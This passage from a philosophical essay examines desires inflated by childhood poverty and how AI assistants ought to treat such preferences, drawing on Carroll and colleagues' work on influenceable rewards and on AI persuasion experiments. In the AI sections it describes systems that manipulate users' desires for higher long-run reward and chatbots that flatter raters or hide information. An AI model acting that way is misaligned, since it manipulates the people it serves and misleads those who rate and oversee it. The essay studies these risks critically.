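Suppose she has a twin sister who shared the flat but, like Elster's fox, decided early on that money was not worth having, and now wants very little of it. If the government pays people according to the strength of their desires, it will give the woman more than her sister, although both were equally cold. This would in effect penalise the sister for having adapted. If it compensates them for their childhood, it should give them equal amounts unless one suffered more.

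| Person | Claim because of the taste, for Dworkin | Claim because of the taste, for Cohen | Claim because of a poor childhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| The woman, if glad that she loves money | No | Yes, unless she could easily lose the taste | Possibly |
| The woman, if she wishes she didn't | Perhaps | Yes, unless she could easily lose the taste | Possibly |
| Her sister, who wants little | No | No | Possibly, and as strong as the woman's |
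| The man who grew up in luxury and is glad of his taste | No | Yes, unless he could easily lose the taste | No |

Whether anyone owes the sisters compensation depends on why they were poor. If an employer cheated their father of his wages, the employer owed the family that money and probably compensation for the effects of going without it. If a flood ruined his business, nobody wronged them, though people who think society should share the losses from bad luck may still say the government should have helped.

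If the woman hates her love of money, she could count it as part of the damage, much as a worker with a bad back can claim for the back as well as for lost wages. But an injured worker asks for treatment, so she should ask for help to care less about money rather than for money to satisfy the desire. If she enjoys loving money, it is hard to see that love as damage.

A government would also struggle to pay for inflated desires specifically, because the research is too mixed for officials to infer from a record of poverty that a person's desires are inflated. They can far more easily establish that a child is living in an unheated flat now. Paying for the heating would spare her the cold and might also prevent her from developing an inflated desire.

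### True preferences

Many governments try to work out which policies would best satisfy people's preferences, for example when they decide where to build a road. They then have to decide which preferences to include.

The economist John Harsanyi answered this question in an essay reprinted in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). He started from a principle he called preference autonomy: a person's own wants and preferences are the only ultimate criterion of what is good for her. But he thought it absurd that we should have as strong an obligation to satisfy people's unreasonable wants as their reasonable ones. He therefore argued that policy should satisfy people's true preferences rather than the manifest preferences they show in their behaviour. Their true preferences are those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible, and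 were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice.

If the woman takes extra shifts because she has misread her pension statement, her manifest preference for work is not her true one. But if she would still want wealth after reading it properly, Harsanyi has to count the desire, and would even give it some priority, because he argued that society should favour intensely felt desires. He also argued that people reveal such desires by taking risks, as when someone flees a despotic government to get a university education. By this reasoning, the woman would strengthen her claim if she risked her savings to become richer.

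Harsanyi's worry about strong emotions that hinder rational choice "at the moment" does not apply to the woman, who has been calmly fond of money for fifty years. A critic might still say that her early poverty left her in the wrong state of mind to choose. But if officials could treat any lasting effect of a hard childhood as an obstacle to rational choice, they could replace her preferences with those of someone who had never been poor, which would defeat the purpose of preference autonomy.

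Harsanyi also excluded antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even when they are true preferences. He reasoned that we count people's preferences out of sympathy, and sympathy with one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another. This hardly applies to her wish for a larger bank balance, but it does apply if she wants her rich cousins to lose their money. Envy may be more common among people who felt deprived as children, as Ahuvia and Wong's survey suggested. An official who applied Harsanyi's rule carelessly would exclude her desire but count a rich man's wish to stay ahead of everyone else, which is easy to mistake for ambition.

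### Laundering preferences

Goodin, in *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy*, calls the removal of objectionable preferences "laundering". He argues that a government can do this for reasons that come from people's own preferences. One of his examples, borrowed from Gerald Dworkin, is a driver who knows the risks and still refuses to wear a seat belt. The driver will need his health to carry out his plans, whatever they are, so when we override his refusal, we appeal to other things he wants.

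Goodin gives five grounds for laundering. They have different implications for the woman:

| Ground | Does it support discounting her desire? |
|---|---|
| Her choices misrepresent what she prefers | Yes, if she works extra shifts because of a mistake about her pension |
| People agree to set aside certain wants if others do the same | Only if she and others would accept such a bargain |
| She wishes that she had different preferences | Yes, if she wishes she cared less about money |
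| Her preferences commit her to something she denies wanting | Perhaps, if overwork threatens the health she needs to go on earning |
| The reason for counting preferences at all is a reason to leave some out | No, because sympathy is no reason to ignore a harmless wish |

None of these grounds involves poverty. A woman who knows her finances, is in good health and is glad that she loves money would keep her full 6.

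Goodin also says that officials may disregard some of a person's demands when they make policy, but that this does not license them to force her to do anything. He thinks voters can hold officials to account afterwards, because people will often come to be grateful to someone who has really helped them. This safeguard is weak when a policy changes what people want. Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that the same adaptive preference can be good for someone from the standpoint of one time in her life and bad from the standpoint of another. The woman might be grateful at seventy if the government had persuaded her to give up her extra shifts, but she might be equally grateful if it had left her alone, so her later approval would not show which policy had served her better.

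Goodin's method is also hard to apply to her for another reason. He distinguishes input filters, which keep certain preferences from counting at all, from output filters, such as legal rights, which rule out certain decisions however many people want them. He favours input filters because a government insults a sadist's victims merely by counting the sadist's wishes. But an official who counts the woman's wish for more savings insults nobody, and he might insult her by refusing to count it. An output filter therefore seems better for desires like hers. A government could cap the bonus it pays on anyone's savings without asking why people save.

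### Whose wants would officials discount?

Goodin has sadists and racists in mind, not people who grew up poor. But if officials may launder preferences, they have to decide where to look for objectionable ones. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (Begon 2015) considers the worry that discounting the preferences of marginalised people excludes them further. Discounting desires inflated by early deprivation could similarly exclude people who grew up poor.

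This can happen even if officials are not prejudiced. The state may have records showing that the woman's family received free school meals and help with the rent, but it has none showing that the rich man's parents spoiled him. If officials subtract the effects of childhood wherever they find evidence of them, they will count her desire for wealth at 2 and his at 9. His desire was one and a half times as strong as hers before the correction, and it now counts four and a half times as much. Officials who grew up comfortably may also regard a comfortable person's attitude to money as normal and think only hers needs explaining.

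Public debate may make the imbalance worse. Goodin observes that people tend to launder their own preferences when they decide things together. Anthropologists found that Thai villagers often voted differently on public works than they had said they would, because the community's good came to matter more to them during the discussion. At a hearing on a savings tax, neither the woman nor the rich man would be likely to say that they love money for its own sake, but he can pay someone to argue that his fortune is good for the economy.

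One safeguard is to apply the same test to everyone. If officials think another thousand pounds is worth little to a person who is already secure, they should say so about the rich man as well as the woman, without considering either person's childhood.

A better safeguard, at least for money, is to avoid measuring how strongly anyone wants it. An agency can instead base its payments on income, health and number of children. Terlazzo warns that a list of basic needs can also be perfectionist, but only if the state presents it as the truth about what is good. The state could instead present the list as a way to make sure that people have what they need to work out what they want.

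Desires can still play a part. In their introduction, Sen and Williams distinguish the view that a thing matters only if someone wants it from the view that it matters in proportion to how much she wants it. An agency could adopt the first without the second, giving people only what they want but deciding how much according to need. Sen and Williams point out that, awkwardly, something could then be highly valuable while a person wants it very slightly and worthless as soon as she stops wanting it. That would be a serious problem for medical treatment, which some deprived people have learned not to want, but it hardly arises for money, since almost everyone wants some.

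## How should AI systems treat desires shaped by outside influence?

Suppose the woman has an AI assistant that manages her calendar and answers offers of work. When an employer offers her a Saturday shift, the assistant has to accept it, turn it down or ask her. Its developers have to decide what it should aim at. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act in line with human values, often assume that a system should satisfy its user's preferences. If early poverty has distorted the woman's preferences, an assistant built on that assumption will act on those distorted preferences. Because it talks to her every day, it could also change what she wants.

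### What choices and ratings show

An assistant usually has to estimate how strongly someone wants things from what she does. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common model, in which people tend to choose what they want most but sometimes slip. Each option c has a utility, U(c), which is a number for how much the person prefers it. The chance that she chooses it is

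P(c) ∝ exp(β × expected U(c))

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and β measures how reliably she chooses what she prefers. If β is 0, she chooses at random. The larger β is, the more rarely she slips.

In the earlier illustration, the woman wants wealth at strength 6 and a free weekend at strength 4. If we treat these as the utilities of working and staying at home, and set β at 0.5, then

chance of working = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.5 × (6 − 4))) ≈ 0.73

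The assistant has to reason in the other direction, from a record of her accepting 73 of the last 100 shifts to utilities that would make this record likely. A difference of 2 fits if β is 0.5, but a difference of 1 fits equally well if β is 1. So the assistant can't tell a strong preference that she follows erratically from a weaker one that she follows carefully, unless its developers assume something about how people choose. More generally, many different sets of preferences would make the same behaviour the best thing to do. Gabriel (2020) discusses this problem in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* under the name "degeneracy", which he takes from Ng and Russell.

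Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a system could give more weight to decisions people make after longer thought. This would help in the woman's case, since she may accept some shifts out of habit within seconds of reading the message. But even if she thought for an hour before accepting, her answer would not show how she came to care about money.

Many chatbots learn from ratings instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and a program called a reward model learns to score the preferred responses higher. Developers then train the chatbot to produce responses that get high scores. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that raters are usually judging whether a response is helpful, truthful or harmless, not reporting what they want for their own lives. If raters like a cheerful message about overtime, their approval is not evidence that overtime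 is good for the woman.

The assistant can't tell from either kind of data where a desire came from. A woman from a comfortable home who also wants wealth at 6 and a weekend at 4 would accept just as many shifts, and the assistant would draw the same conclusion about her. Someone saving for a new roof might accept as many too. If the assistant assumed she wanted money for its own sake, it would mistakenly keep filling her weekends after she had paid the roofer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues complain that AI researchers use "reward" both for what is desirable in itself and for what is only a means.

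An assistant that reads the woman's messages might find a story about the coin meter and infer that poverty strengthened her love of money. The evidence about childhood and greed gives little support for that inference. If developers told the assistant to discount desires wherever it found signs of hardship, it would treat her as the officials do when they correct her desire but not the rich man's.

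### Should a system aim at what people choose?

Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, compares six aims for an AI system. It could follow a person's instructions, her intentions, the preferences she reveals by her behaviour, the preferences she would have if she were rational and informed, her interests, or moral values.

He has three objections to revealed preferences. People sometimes prefer what harms them, for example because of an addiction. They also have preferences about how others should live, some of them malicious. And some preferences are adaptive, as Sen observed, so a system that responded to them could act on data that reflects entrenched discrimination.

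A woman who has gone without medical treatment for so long that she hardly wants it might use an assistant that learns from her behaviour. It would learn that she never books appointments, so it would book none. Since she would not complain, its developers might count this as a success.

For the secure woman, the same method would err in the opposite direction, if it erred at all, by overstating what more wealth would do for her. Gabriel's argument does not establish that her choices overstate this, but it does show that the assistant can't settle the question by collecting more of them. Even a thousand accepted shifts would only make the assistant more confident about what she prefers.

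Gabriel doubts that informed preferences would solve the problem. Relying on them would remove errors from ignorance or poor reasoning, but on Hume's view a rational and fully informed person can still have aims that harm her. An assistant that tried to predict the result of Brandt's test might conclude that the woman would still want wealth at 6, and without data on such tests it would be guessing.

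He finds interests more promising. He thinks that people disagree less about well-being than about what it is rational to want, and that most accept goods such as health, shelter, education and social relationships. This agreement would be enough for the assistant to book a medical appointment. But the secure woman already has the basic goods, and a list that everyone accepts is unlikely to settle how another thousand pounds compares with a weekend with her friends.

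Gabriel ultimately prefers to align systems with principles that combine some direction by the user with limits on what the system may do. Because people disagree about morality, he thinks the main task is to find a fair way of choosing these principles. He mentions Mill's principle that people should be free to act as they wish unless they harm others. An assistant that followed it would accept the shift if the woman asked it to, whatever it had calculated about her good.

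### A good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also reject preferences as the target, but they think it is unclear how to build a system that does what is morally right in general. They propose that a system should meet the standards appropriate to its role. A program that sorts the woman's bank transactions only needs to sort them correctly, while a general-purpose assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant.

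Standards for a good AI assistant might include not presuming to know what a user wants and not assuming that a preference she shows in one setting holds in another. When she faces a hard choice between options that are good in very different ways, the assistant would help her make an informed choice instead of trying to optimise her life. It would respect her values, which can take priority over what she asks for at the moment, and leave them room to change without manipulating her. It would also respect other people, so it might refuse to help her harm them.

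When the woman considers the Saturday shift, such an assistant might remind her that she has promised to see her niece, ask which she would rather do, and follow her answer. Like a good financial adviser, it wouldn't need to decide whether to count her desire for wealth at 6, 2 or 0.

Asking works less well for small decisions. An assistant that summarises the news for her has to choose whether to put an article about savings rates or one about walking holidays first. It can't ask her about every article, and the order might affect what she comes to care about. The rule that her values take priority over her requests also doesn't settle the main dispute. It supports the shift if she regards thrift and wealth as among her deepest values, but it supports the visit to her niece if she regards them as a habit she would like to lose.

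The standards also forbid manipulation without defining it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that people will have to work out the standards together. They also say that preferences adapted to an oppressive or addictive environment are no more rational than the person's earlier ones. To know what the assistant may do, we need to know which changes in a person's desires are acceptable, especially when the assistant causes them.

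### When the system changes the desire

Arneson's worry about desire theories applies to any system that aims to satisfy people's preferences, since such a system can succeed by getting people to want what it can easily give them. An AI system could do this to millions of people without any developer intending it.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) provides a precise way to describe the problem. Programmers often represent a system's task as a Markov decision process, which has four parts: a set S of possible states of the world, a set A of actions the system can take, a rule T for how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, and a reward function R that scores each step and never changes. The system looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that will earn the highest total score.

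Carroll and colleagues let it change. Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process has five parts:

⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

Here θ (theta) stands for the person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and Θ is the set of all the states of mind she could come to have. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. The transition rule becomes

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

which gives the chance that, if the world is in state s, the person is in state of mind θ and the system takes action a, the world will next be in state s′ and the person in state of mind θ′. An action can therefore change both the world and the standard by which the person judges it.

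In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He does not want to see them, so the first one scores −100. But seeing it makes him enjoy them, and each later one scores 100. If the system adds up these scores over three or more steps, its best policy is to make Bob a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues call this case normatively ambiguous because the best policy under Bob's original preferences differs from the best policy under his new ones.

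A change in someone's love of money can have the same structure. Martin grew up in comfort and uses an AI assistant to manage his savings. At first he gives wealth and friendship a weight of 5 each. The assistant sends him charts of what he could be worth at sixty and congratulates him on every deposit, and after a year his weight on wealth has risen to 8. He could lead the richer life A or the more sociable life B from the earlier calculation. He initially ranks life B higher, by 6.5 to 6.0, but after the year he ranks life A higher, by 8.7 to 7.7.

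Martin now wants wealth exactly as much as the woman does, but poverty shaped her desire and software shaped his.

### Eight notions of alignment

To tell the assistant what to do, its developers have to choose which of Martin's desires should judge the result. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing:

| Notion | Desires that judge the result | What the assistant should do for Martin |
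|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those he has at each moment | Encourage him to get rich, if it plans two or more years ahead |
| Final reward | Those he ends up with | Encourage him |
| Initial reward | Those he starts with | Leave his desires alone |
| Natural shifts | Those he would have had without the assistant | Leave them alone, if they would have stayed the same |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those he has at each moment, but the assistant must not alter how they develop | Leave them alone |
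| Myopic reward | Those he has now, looking only one step ahead | Leave them alone, unless encouragement pleases him at once |
| Privileged reward | Those the developers consider correct | Whatever that choice implies |
| ParetoUD | All those he could come to have | Act only if none of them would judge the result worse than inaction |

Real-time reward sounds reasonable, since Martin is the one who experiences each year. Suppose each total for a life is what he gets from one year of it, and the change in his desires takes effect after the first year. If the assistant leaves him alone, he leads life B and gets 6.5 every year. If it encourages him, he leads life A:

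first year: 6.0 against 6.5

first two years: 6.0 + 8.7 = 14.7 against 6.5 + 6.5 = 13.0

By the end of the second year, the gains from the encouragement have made up for the losses. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases with two states of mind, where a person who leaves the first can't return to it. If the person's average satisfaction can be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change. They argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have this kind of objective.

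Final reward makes the problem worse because it gives no weight to Martin's earlier desires. The assistant compares 8.7 with 6.5 and encourages him even if he objects for most of the first year. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles this objective. Raters judge a response after reading it, so a chatbot can score well by flattering them or hiding information.

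Initial reward protects Martin, since his starting desires favour life B, but it would not protect the woman. She already wants wealth at strength 8 when her assistant first meets her, so the assistant would judge what is good for her by that desire. If she began to care more about her friends at sixty-five, the assistant would go on pursuing life A, and might even try to revive her old enthusiasm for wealth. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in".

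Initial reward doesn't always prevent influence either. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate living as one. A system that served his initial ambition would encourage him to become a poet and keep him writing while he grew more and more unhappy. Similarly, a man who dreamed of being rich might become rich and find that he detested having to think about money.

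Natural shifts are the changes Martin's desires would have undergone without the assistant. If he would have become more sociable after retiring, the assistant would take that into account. But if he needed its help to see that he was neglecting his friends, the improvement wouldn't count. The woman's childhood was over before the assistant arrived, so on this view the effects of poverty are also part of the natural course of her desires.

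Constrained real-time reward also forbids the assistant to alter that course. This stops the charts and congratulations, but could also stop a reminder to phone a friend, if phoning would make Martin value friendship more. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only policy this rule allows is to do nothing.

Shortening an AI system's horizon removes some kinds of influence and encourages others. A myopic system ignores the future, so it has no reason to change Martin for the sake of later benefits. Life B is better by 0.5 in the first year, so the system leaves him alone. But if the congratulations themselves gave him 1 unit of pleasure that year, life A would score 7.0 and the system would encourage him. Similarly, clickbait gets a click now but loses the reader's trust later, and a myopic system ignores that loss.

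Privileged reward avoids these problems if developers choose the right desires. They might use the desires of a fully informed adviser, or those the woman would have had after a comfortable childhood. But choosing an adviser or a childhood raises the same difficulties as before, and a company would now be making the choice for its customers.

### When every possible self has a veto

Carroll and colleagues designed ParetoUD (the "UD" stands for "unambiguous desirability") to avoid choosing between desires. A policy is unambiguously desirable if, in every state of mind they could reach, the person would judge it at least as good as the system doing nothing. The system must choose such a policy, but not one the person would judge worse than another in some of those states of mind and better in none.

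For Martin, encouragement fails, because his initial desires rank life A below life B. But suppose the assistant could find him a better savings account, which would raise his satisfaction with wealth from 0.4 to 0.5 and cost him no time with his friends:

with wealth at 5: 5 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.9 = 7.0, up from 6.5

with wealth at 8: 8 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.9 = 8.5, up from 7.7

Switching accounts fits both sets of desires, so the assistant may do it. This seems right, and it shows that the rule can permit useful actions even when a person's desires conflict.

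However, any desire Martin could come to have can block an action. Suppose he might also read some philosophy and become an ascetic who slightly dislikes being rich, with a weight of −1 on wealth. Moving his money to the better account would then lower his score from 4.1 to 4.0, so the assistant would have to leave it where it was. A more capable system could lead people to a wider range of desires, so the rule would tend to allow it to do less.

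Studying the structure of the problem more closely does not settle the question either. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story behind one of their examples, while keeping the numbers the same, may make the influence seem welcome. If the assistant had raised Martin's love of music from 5 to 8 instead of his love of money, and he had gone to more concerts and seen less of his friends, many people would object less. The model includes his desires and the system's effect on them, but not what music or money is worth. Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no definitive notion of the best policy when desires change, but they are cautiously optimistic that systems could learn to help people acceptably, as people often manage to help each other.

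Their model also has no direct way to represent a desire about one's own desires. Martin might have told the assistant on the first day that he did not want to become a man who thinks about money all the time. That desire differs from ranking life B above life A, and it seems a better reason to stop sending him charts.

### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, give such wishes a larger role. They think AI systems will inevitably affect what people want, so developers should govern the change instead of trying to prevent it. In their model, a person's preferences have several layers, from immediate wants and practical goals to identity and values. They also separate beliefs from preferences, and what a system does from how it presents information. For example, Martin's assistant could recommend the same deposit with or without congratulations.

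The system tries to improve the person's well-being, but only within five constraints:

- **Inner coherence:** it should not create too much conflict between the layers of her preferences.
- **Reflective endorsement:** at the end of the period, she should not regret too much of what happened.
- **Bounded influence:** it should not move her preferences too far from where they would otherwise have been.
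- **Epistemic integrity:** it should not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** when it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

Several of these would help Martin. If the charts exaggerated how much he needed for retirement, epistemic integrity would rule them out. If the assistant was unsure how much he cared about his friends, it should avoid advice that would lead him to lose those friendships, since he could not easily get them back.

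Reflective endorsement is weaker protection, because Kanwal and Tran judge it by the person's preferences at the end. By then Martin ranks life A higher and may be grateful for the encouragement. Reflective endorsement therefore shares the weakness of final reward, and the constraint on influence has to provide most of the protection.

They measure influence by comparing the person's expected preferences under the system with those under a baseline. If Δ(t) is the distance between the two at time t, then

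Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

and Δ(t) must also stay below a fixed maximum at every time t. B is a budget for the total. Suppose Martin's weight on wealth over four years is 5, 6, 7 and 8 with the assistant, and would have stayed at 5 without it. The distances are 0, 1, 2 and 3, which add up to 6. A budget of 4 would rule the encouragement out.

The result depends heavily on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran say the right comparison for an educational system might be a human tutor. If we compared Martin's assistant with a keen human adviser under whom his weight would have been 5, 6, 7 and 7, the total distance would be only 1, and the assistant could continue.

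The sum also counts a small lasting change again every year, so a change of 1 would eventually exceed any fixed budget, even if Martin was glad of it. Kanwal and Tran describe the maximum for each time as a limit on speed, but in their formula it limits the size of the gap, however slowly the gap opens.

Distance also ignores direction, which is another drawback in the woman's case. If an assistant helped her reduce her love of money from 8 to 5 over the same four years, the total would again be 6, which exceeds the budget of 4, so the help would not be allowed. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge a version of this problem. They say that a baseline of no intervention works for limiting manipulation but not for cases where a person's existing preferences reflect structural harm, such as discrimination or addiction, and where intervention may be needed to preserve her agency. Childhood poverty might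 be another such case, but to apply the exception, someone would have to decide that the woman's love of money is a harm and not just a result of one.

They criticise ParetoUD for being likely to recommend inaction in most real situations. That criticism is fair where a person's possible desires differ widely, but the savings account shows that it doesn't always hold. Their own proposal is less restrictive only because it leaves developers to choose the budget, the baseline and the measure of distance. They present it as a sketch and have not tested it on people.

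### How much can a conversation change?

All these examples assume that a system can change what people want, but the best experiments so far concern opinions. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Hackenburg and others (2025) found that AI systems persuade people mainly by giving them many facts, and that tailoring messages to the person has only small effects. Lin and colleagues (2025) found that AI systems persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence. But an earlier study by Matz and others found that messages matched to a person's psychological profile were more persuasive, so it remains uncertain how much tailoring matters.

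In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how well AI systems and skilled people persuade others, using four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. Conversations in the first experiment lasted about 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about a nonpolitical topic.

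| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems seem to have won by writing more. They averaged 294 words a message, compared with 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims in each conversation. When the researchers restricted an AI system to human speed and length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters.

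The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to an AI system or a canvasser and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI system raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. Participants gave real money, but giving 20 pence more after a conversation doesn't necessarily mean that a person has come to care more about children.

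The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Participants were also poor at telling which persuaders were making things up. These results suggest that plausible falsehoods may change people's attitudes as much as facts do. They are only indirect evidence against Brandt's test, because they concern opinions rather than intrinsic desires and the researchers did not randomly assign true and false claims. They more strongly support having developers check what their systems tell people, since users can't be relied on to notice errors.

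### From opinions to lasting desires

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again. Among the 2,782 who rated the policies again, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI system nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving.

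A single conversation can have a large effect, but most of that effect disappears within a year, while the woman's love of money has lasted for fifty years. These results therefore don't show that an AI system could give anyone a desire like hers.

They also don't show that it couldn't. Martin talks to his assistant every week, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that the real-world effects of AI persuasion may depend on how often people talk to it. We can't estimate the effect of a hundred conversations by multiplying 1.9 by a hundred, because later conversations may repeat the same facts, and people who already agree have less room to change their minds. But a person who acts on an opinion may form habits and friendships that support it. If Martin starts saving because of a chart, and later enjoys comparing balances with a colleague, his interest in saving could continue without the assistant.

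Changing someone's opinion also differs from changing what they want for its own sake. A person can come to agree with a tax on savings without gaining a new desire of that kind. An assistant that convinced Martin his pension was too small would have given him only an instrumental desire for more money. To produce a desire like the woman's, it would have to increase how much he wants wealth for its own sake.

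Kanwal and Tran cite evidence of influence on a larger scale, including an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing what people saw affected the emotions they expressed. This evidence also does not show a change in what anyone wanted for its own sake.

Researchers could test whether an AI assistant can inflate a desire for wealth. They could randomly give half of a group of financially secure people an assistant that praises saving, and the other half one that only answers questions about money. After a year, they would use Brandt's test to measure how much each group wanted wealth for its own sake. They would then remove the assistants and repeat the test a year later. If the first group still wanted wealth more, and held no mistaken beliefs about their pensions, the assistant would have produced something like an inflated desire.

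### Is the system like a poor childhood?

The argument from origin is no stronger when software shaped a desire than when poverty did. Neither the woman nor Martin set out to love money. Both may now endorse the desire, so their endorsement is poor evidence that the influence was harmless. The strength of their desire may also be a poor guide to how much more wealth would benefit them.

Unlike the woman, Martin has an earlier set of adult desires. Before he used the assistant, he had friends, a job and some experience of both spending and saving, and he preferred life B. That was the considered judgement of a real person, whereas the woman's comfortable self never existed. This gives Martin some reason to ask whether he learned something about money or merely got used to hearing about it. He may still have been wrong before, since people often improve their desires as adults.

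An AI system's influence on desires is also easier to measure than poverty's. Nobody can raise the same child twice, once in poverty and once in comfort, so we can only guess that poverty added 4 to the woman's desire. But a company can randomly assign users to different versions of an assistant and compare what they want afterwards. This would show whether its product makes people want money more on average, though not how much it affected Martin.

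An assistant may also encourage Martin because developers trained it to maximise deposits, and his desire raises its score. The woman became attached to coins because poverty left her cold, and poverty had no such objective. No one can now change her childhood, but companies could change the assistant. They could stop rewarding it for deposits, drop the congratulations, or let users say in advance which of their desires they do not want it to strengthen. Carroll and colleagues warn that economic incentives will often conflict with users' well-being, so companies may have little wish to make these changes.

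This gives developers a stronger reason to avoid inflating desires than to try to reduce those that people already have. To reduce the woman's love of money, they would have to judge that she wants it too much and change her without her asking. They can leave Martin's desires as they found them without making any such judgement about him. But if the woman's own assistant congratulates her whenever her balance rises, it may be helping to keep her desire strong, and its developers can stop that without first deciding how her childhood affected her.
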